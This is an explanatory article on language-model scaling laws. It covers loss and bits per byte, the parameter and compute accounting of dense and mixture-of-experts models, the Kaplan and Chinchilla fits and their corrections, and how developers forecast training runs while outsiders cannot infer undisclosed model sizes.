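# Scaling laws, forecasting model performance from compute, and what undisclosed model size hides from outside evaluators

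## Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how well a language model predicts text, given the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used to train it. Developers can use these formulas to estimate how good a model will be before paying to train it. People outside the company may not know the model's size even after using it for a year, because the leading developers stopped publishing sizes in 2023.

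In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how the prediction error of its models had fallen since GPT-3.5. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published a similar chart for Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and neither chart included model sizes.

### Loss on a four-token sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

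Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and suppose a model gives the true tokens these probabilities (invented, and chosen as powers of two to keep the arithmetic easy):

| True next token | Probability p | −ln p | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
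| really | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| like | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| Average | | 1.73 | 2.5 |

The loss is the average of the third column, 1.73. In general, for a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens).

Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0, while one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that a model cannot get a low loss by memorizing it.

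Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 5.66, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 5.66 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart plots the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss itself. Small changes in loss can accompany very large differences in what a model can do. On the chart, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1 and raises the typical probability of the true next token (the geometric mean) from 37% to 47%.

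### Why losses from different companies do not compare

Suppose a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives these pieces probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, as before, so the total for the sentence is still 10 bits. That total is now divided by five tokens instead of four, which lowers the average to 2 bits, the loss to 1.39 and the perplexity to 4. The loss is a fifth lower, although the model predicts the sentence no better than before.

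The usual repair is to divide by something the tokenizer cannot change, the number of bytes in the text. "I really like chocolate" has 23 characters of one byte each, so it costs 10/23 = 0.43 bits per byte under either tokenizer. The conversion, which *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, prescribes for models with different vocabularies, is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2.

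Some developers already report loss in bits per byte. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, uses this measure to compare its untuned models in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Microsoft didn't need to convert its score when it joined OpenAI in publishing, because it used the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use OpenAI's own test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called that access a special case and said other labs might need bits per byte, in remarks collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

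Bits per byte still depends on the text being measured. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte on web pages and 0.337 on code from GitHub, because code is more predictable. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, while Anthropic uses different data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that these differences allow readers to compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

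Dividing by bytes does not remove every effect of the tokenizer either. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored models that gave every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss on each token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and these effects do not cancel. On English web text, the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 got the best score. Among 85 models trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, they found only weak correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores, the strongest being −0.30 on a set of school mathematics problems. The scores of these models varied little more than the noise between runs, so the result is poor evidence about models of very different strength. But it is a good reason not to read much into a small gap in bits per byte between two companies' models.

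### Parameters and tokens

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token is represented as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer multiplies that vector by matrices. Nearly all the parameters are entries in these matrices. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates N for a standard transformer as roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the vector. By this estimate, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, because their fits were cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them, but the difference is small for large models.

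A much bigger ambiguity comes from the mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer holds a pool of such networks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write the resulting sizes as two sums. With E experts, of which each token uses K,

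total parameters = always-used parameters + E × parameters per expert

active parameters = always-used parameters + K × parameters per expert.

In their example of 128 experts with 4 in use, a token uses 3.125% of the experts but a larger share of the model, since attention (the part that lets a token draw on earlier ones) and some other components run for every token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an extreme case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, according to Kimi (2026), the company's product site. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts the active parameters at 104 billion. Each token therefore uses 1.8% of the experts and 3.7% of the parameters. Either parameter count could truthfully be given as the model's size. The memory needed to hold the model depends on the total,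 and the arithmetic per token depends on the active count, so an outsider who infers a size has to know which count the evidence bears on.

Training tokens, D, are the tokens a model processes during training. The 2020 dataset of Kaplan and colleagues held 96 gigabytes of text, or about 16 billion words. Their tokenizer turned this into 23 billion tokens, which is 1.4 tokens per word and about four bytes per token. Most large models of the following two years trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), trained on 33 trillion.

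### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed. We can derive C from N and D with a short argument.

Take a single parameter in one of the matrices. When the model makes a prediction, the forward pass, this parameter multiplies one number from the incoming vector, and the product goes into a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error. It has to find how the loss would change if the incoming vector changed, so that the correction can travel on to earlier layers, and how it would change if the parameter itself changed, so that the parameter can move. Each of these again takes one multiplication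 and one addition per parameter. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, writes the bookkeeping out for one matrix: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Over all parameters and all training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 6ND rule is accurate to within about 10% for ordinary models. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times what 6ND gives. The rule mainly leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in attention, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this work because their models were much wider than one-twelfth of the text length, which was only 85 for texts of 1,024 tokens. At a million tokens, one-twelfth would be about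 83,000, so attention has to be counted separately for very long texts.

The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token, so for a mixture of experts N has to be the active parameter count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. Its training compute comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active count and 3.2 × 10²⁶ with the total, which is more than thirty times too high. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already multiplied by the fraction of parameters active for each token, because one model in its comparison used only half of its parameters at a time.

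Closed models seem to be closer to these figures than many people think. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That ceiling is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. It does not reveal the models' sizes, because C fixes only the product of N and D. A model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP could have 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or 100 billion active parameters and 167 trillion tokens.

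### Pretraining, post-training and answering

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models, places a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training, but the division that matters for loss is between learning to predict text and the training that follows.

Post-training shapes how the model goes about tasks. For DeepSeek-V4, it began with separate copies of the model for mathematics, coding and other fields. Each copy learned from selected examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A single model then learned to imitate all of these specialized copies. None of this shows up in a published loss curve. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend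 on the reinforcement learning stage, so a developer can improve a product a great deal without changing that loss.

Outside evaluators also can't tell from a product's name which base model it uses. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's releases as modifications of one another in a family tree that the company keeps secret, and offers only a best guess at that tree.

Answering also takes computation. Generating a token requires a forward pass but no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter, again leaving attention aside. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or about 10¹⁵ for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, can generate nearly four times as many tokens with the same computation. When allowed more tokens for reasoning, it gets results comparable to Pro's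 on reasoning tasks, but it still does worse on knowledge. A benchmark score therefore reflects the computation used to answer as well as the model's size and training. OpenAI notes that such reasoning drastically raises capability without improving perplexity.

### Who the outsiders are

An outside evaluator is anyone who assesses a model without working for its developer, and some see much more than others. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, under agreements with developers. Non-profit testers such as METR sometimes get confidential access, but the public may not learn what they find. Academics do their closest work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Customers see a model's answers, speed and prices.

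METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss curve, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), uses the 13 published points and discusses what additional data would help. Raschka welcomed the chart but asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI had used dates, and dates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from using it better.

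## How loss falls as size, data and compute grow

To make a scaling law, researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measure their losses. They then choose a formula with a few unknown constants and fit those constants to the measurements. No theory supplies the constants, and they hold for one recipe (an architecture, a tokenizer, a method of adjusting the parameters), one mixture of data, and roughly the range of sizes tried. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) points out that L(N, D) would ideally mean the loss of the best possible model with N parameters and D training tokens, but in practice researchers measure the loss of the single configuration they chose.

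### The first power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which loss is proportional to x^−k for some quantity x, such as the number of parameters. Every tenfold increase in x then lowers the loss by the same percentage. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line with slope −k.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) looked for such lines in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. For language modeling, they took portions ranging from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word dataset and searched for the model size that did best on each. Loss fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text.

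Their language models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Models with four layers did about 1.5% worse than models with two, but both lines had the same slope, as did the line for a quite different recurrent design. In their tests, a better architecture moved the line down without making it steeper. They also expected the line to bend at both ends, because a model with very little data can only guess, and a model with a great deal of data eventually reaches an error it cannot reduce. They never reached that irreducible error on a real task.

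Kaplan and colleagues extended this work to transformers and to three quantities at once. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one quantity held the model back, loss followed

L ∝ N^−0.076, L ∝ D^−0.095 or L ∝ C^−0.050.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The shape of the model mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their power laws depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

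"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, which is why models grew so fast after 2020 while the amount of training text hardly changed.

### Chinchilla's three terms

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, reopened the question with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the loss as a sum:

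L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which stays the same however many parameters or training tokens are added. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss, because several words could follow a phrase like "I really like" and it could only give each of them its correct probability. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by 18%.

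Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into these three parts for a theoretical reason, but they found the constants entirely by fitting the formula to data. They minimized the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using a penalty that gives less weight to outliers than squared error does.

### Splitting a compute budget

A developer with a fixed budget C can buy a larger model or more training, but not both. Under the rule C = 6ND, choosing N also sets D to C/(6N), so the loss becomes

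L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The lowest loss is where the slope with respect to N is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simpler condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At this point, a 1% larger model would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

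N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one-half. Size and data then grow at the same rate, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget.

The published constants imply that the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated this exponent in two ways without the formula. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of each U-shaped curve of loss against size, which gave 0.49. By these two estimates, with ten times the compute, the best model is about three times larger and trained on about three times as many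 tokens. At Chinchilla's scale, both methods give a best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, had less than 2 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used nearly the same compute in a very different way:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
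| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its parameter term, so adding parameters could hardly have lowered its loss. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 to the predicted loss, and its extra training text subtracts 0.09. DeepMind trained Chinchilla and found that it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents from many sources, while needing about a quarter as much compute to run.

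This test was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. Hoffmann and colleagues made a more careful comparison at 10²¹ FLOP. They trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan's law recommends for that budget, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. They built both with the same proportions. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

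### Why the two studies disagreed

Both groups fitted the best model size N as a power of compute C, N ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues published a = 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.50. If a developer increases compute a thousandfold, the best model size grows by a factor of 155 under the first exponent and 32 under the second.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan's schedule spread this decrease over about 130 billion tokens, so the learning rate had barely fallen when a model was measured after 10 billion.

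Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup and then changed one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages:

| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tried |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
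| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's uncorrected fit gave 0.88. The published figure includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text per training step.)

The output layer turns the model's last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's computation out of their totals, which made the compute about 10% too low for the largest models in Porian's set and about 90% too low for the smallest. Their warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, so the smallest models needed extra text just to complete it. Both mistakes distorted the results for small models most, which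 changed the slope of the fitted line. The learning-rate decay had little effect. Matching it to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, which can make up half or more of a small model's parameters. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, then fitted those curves with the embeddings left out of the count. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's, even though the formula's true exponent is about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

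The same paper traces another mismatch to the irreducible loss, E, which Kaplan's laws leave out. Without it, they predict that loss will eventually approach zero. Over a limited range, a curve that is flattening towards a floor looks much like a power law with a small exponent. Chinchilla's formula implies that only the loss above E follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.18. By that estimate, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E.

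The two groups weight the causes differently, but both arrive at Chinchilla's split between model size and data. Developers had extrapolated from small models, so an accounting choice that makes almost no difference to a large model led them to build large models with the wrong balance of the two.

### How firm the constants are

The Chinchilla fit also contained errors. At Chinchilla's compute, the constants printed in the paper imply an optimum of 33 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or about 90 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20.

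Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to rounding and a mistake in the fitting program. The original data were not public, so they reconstructed the sizes, compute and losses from the position and color of each point on a chart in the original paper's PDF. The published exponents had too few decimal places. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The more serious mistake was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit.

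The early stop also made the uncertainty look much too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on size, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would take about 600,000 training runs to establish. Their own fit is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

With unrounded constants, the corrected formula gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's compute, which is almost exactly what DeepMind built. It supports the Chinchilla paper's recommendation better than the original formula did, but it raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. It also changes the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla to 2.00 and 1.97, about half as far apart as before. The new constants are still uncertain. The constant 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, because a change in one constant can largely make up for a change in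 another.

Such problems are common. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 19 supplied their analysis code and only 17 supplied the scores or saved models behind the analysis. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fitted their law to fewer than 50. Li and colleagues then refitted three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time. Using a single learning rate for every model size changed the law dramatically, as did dropping the largest models. In one test, the choice of which models to train determined the result. When they kept only runs with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 at large scale, and when they kept only runs with 22 or more, it was above 22.

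A formula that fits small models well can still be far off at large scale. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, fitted Chinchilla's formula in the standard way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. These are the extremes that the data allow, so a typical forecast should do better, and part of the spread arises because the standard fits were not as close as they could have been. But better fitting alone does not solve the problem. In an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

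The formula itself may also need changing. Chinchilla's formula adds the effects of size and data separately, whereas Kaplan's lets them interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two, which cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds on one large public set of runs.

### Training past the optimum

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers usually have other goals too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the 20-to-1 rule ignores the cost of running the model after training. That cost grows with the number of active parameters, so a company with many users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer.

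Training a model smaller than the optimum on more tokens raises the loss only slightly at first, because the U-shaped curve of loss against model size is nearly flat at the bottom. In Besiroglu's fit, a model with half the optimal number of parameters and twice the tokens has a loss only 0.005 higher for the same compute. To match Chinchilla's loss, a model of 35 billion parameters would need 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but generating each token would take half as much.

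Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, asked whether scaling laws still work this far from the optimum. They wrote M for the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, and assumed that α and β are equal. Since C = 6ND, a model then has N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6), and Chinchilla's formula becomes

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η, with η = α/2.

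M appears only in the brackets, so if a developer holds M fixed and adds compute, the reducible loss should fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every M. Overtraining should only shift the line upwards. Gadre and colleagues found such parallel lines on three datasets, for ratios from 20 to 640. Using small runs, only one of which was overtrained, they accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute.

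An overtrained model therefore falls on the same family of curves as any other, and its loss doesn't show that it is small. The term "overtrained" is also ambiguous for a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter.

### Mixtures of experts

Chinchilla's formula assumes a dense model and so uses one parameter count, N, but a mixture-of-experts model has both a total count and a count of the parameters active for each token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) described the gap between the two counts with sparsity, S, the share of experts that a token does not use. They trained models of many sizes and sparsities on fixed compute budgets and found that sparser models reached a lower loss on every budget. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense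 one but fewer active parameters. Each token therefore took less arithmetic, so the sparse model could train on more tokens within the same budget.

They proposed adding two terms to Chinchilla's formula, where N is now the total number of parameters:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ × N^γ).

The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same form to new runs, with a slightly different definition of sparsity, and found the same pattern at all five budgets it tested.

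*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports that lower sparsity gives better performance when the total number of parameters is fixed. Under that condition, a less sparse model does more arithmetic on every token, so the result need not contradict that of Abnar and colleagues, who held compute fixed. In the 2026 paper, the total parameter count alone explained 93% of the variation in performance, the active count alone explained 64%, and the total count and sparsity together explained 98%.

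Other formulas include still more variables. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) uses active parameters, tokens and the number of experts, based on more than 280 experiments. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from a team at Tencent and the University of Macau, uses five factors, including the proportion of experts that process every token, based on 446 experiments. These formulas all come from models far smaller than the leading ones, but they all indicate that a single parameter count is not enough to predict a sparse model's loss.

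### Repeated text and better text

The formula also assumes that every training token is new. Developers are running short of new text, so they train on some of it several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a common rule of thumb from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. About four epochs do almost no harm, useful gains continue until about 16, and they end by about 40. Muennighoff's law replaces D with a smaller, "effective" amount of data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that each extra epoch adds less to this amount than the one before, and that the total can never pass a fixed ceiling.

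But repetition can also make a model worse, which a ceiling on useful data cannot express. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with runs on new text. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the model ended with a higher loss than if it had stopped after one epoch. They kept Chinchilla's formula and added a penalty that grows with

z = (R − 1) × N/U,

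where R is the number of epochs and U the number of different tokens. This version fitted their runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data version. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also concluded that Chinchilla's simple sum is the wrong form for repeated data, and they got a better fit by letting size and data interact.

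In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. With a fixed supply of text, extra compute eventually stops lowering the loss. For 500 million different tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and going beyond either number raises the loss. Most of their models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so these numbers may not hold for much larger ones.

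Loss depends on the order of the training data as well as the amount. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats through training, loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. Model size and the numbers of new and repeated tokens were the same in both cases.

Better text also changes the curve. If a model learns more from each token, the data term shrinks faster, so a developer that improves its data can report a lower loss without changing the model's size, the number of tokens or the compute. The best model for a given budget is also larger. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeepSeek, which found that developers with higher-quality data should use fewer tokens per parameter. The kind of text seems to matter less to the balance between size and tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on other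 datasets, the exponent on size was 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

### One loss, many models

Suppose an outsider knows that a dense model has the loss that Besiroglu's fit gives for Chinchilla, 1.97, and even knows all five constants of the law. The equation still has two unknowns, N and D, and many pairs solve it:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
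| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 200 billion | 640 billion | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 500 billion | 430 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The largest of these models is 25 times the size of the smallest. A model with this loss must have at least about 11 billion parameters, because the parameter term alone would make a smaller model's loss too high, however much text it was trained on. There is no upper limit, because a larger model trained on less text can always have the same loss.

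An outsider who also knew the training compute could narrow the choice to two models with the same loss and compute, one with 35 billion parameters and the other with 200 billion. They might guess that a company with many customers chose the smaller one. To be sure, they would need the number of training tokens, D. They could then calculate the number of parameters from D and the compute, C, as N = C/(6D), without using the loss.

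Outsiders also don't know the constants in a closed model's scaling law. These constants depend on the developer's training recipe, data and test text, and the developer finds them by training small models that it doesn't publish. If the model is a mixture of experts, its loss also depends on its sparsity.

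## How developers forecast a training run and choose its target

Developers can typically train a model of their largest size only once, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out. They therefore experiment on small models and use a scaling law to predict how the large one will turn out. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Fix a recipe, with rules that give the architecture, learning rate and other settings for a model of any size.
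2. Train a series of small models with it.
3. Fit a curve to their losses.
4. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run.
5. Settle on a budget and read off the loss it should buy, or pick a loss and work out the budget.
6. Start the large run and compare its loss with the forecast as training proceeds.

The loss that the developer expects and plans for is the loss target.

### A ladder of small models

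Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the early steps in detail. Microsoft uses a series of models it calls a scaling ladder, ranging from 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines almost everything else about each model, including its width, so a bigger model is a scaled-up copy of a smaller one.

Within an experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter. Compute then determines both model size and training tokens, so Microsoft can write loss as a function of compute alone:

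L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss.

Microsoft had to decide which loss to minimize. It tests models on nearly 40 sets of held-out text and combines the results into one number. Code counts for 50% of that number, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. The weights matter because improving a model's results in one category can worsen them in another.

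### From a target loss to a budget

To find the compute that a target loss L* requires, a developer solves the formula for C:

C = ((L* − c)/a)^(1/b).

Suppose the constants are a = 0.8, b = −0.2 and c = 0.6, which are invented for illustration, and compute is measured in units of the largest of the small runs. That run has a loss of 1.4. To reach a loss of 0.8, the large run needs (0.2/0.8)^−5 = 4^5 = 1,024 times as much compute. To reach 0.79, it would need 1,323 times as much.

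Now suppose the irreducible loss is really 0.62. The small runs might not reveal the mistake, because slightly different values of a and b can make up for it:

| | Developer's fit | True curve |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| b | −0.2000 | −0.2033 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Loss at 0.01 units of compute | 2.610 | 2.610 |
| Loss at 0.1 units | 1.868 | 1.866 |
| Loss at 1 unit | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| Loss at 1,024 units | 0.800 | 0.811 |
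| Compute needed for a loss of 0.80 | 1,024 | 1,355 |

The curves never differ by more than 0.003 over the range of the small runs, but reaching the target takes 32% more compute on the true curve. If the developer had budgeted $100 million, reaching it would actually cost $132 million. Stopping at $100 million would leave the loss just 1.3% above the target.

Microsoft uses the same inversion to evaluate design changes. It calculates how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the new design's loss, then divides that by the compute the new design used. A result of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more compute. One alternative to its mixture-of-experts layout, which Microsoft did not adopt, scored 1.03 when Microsoft counted FLOP but 0.82 when it counted training time, because the chips ran the alternative less efficiently.

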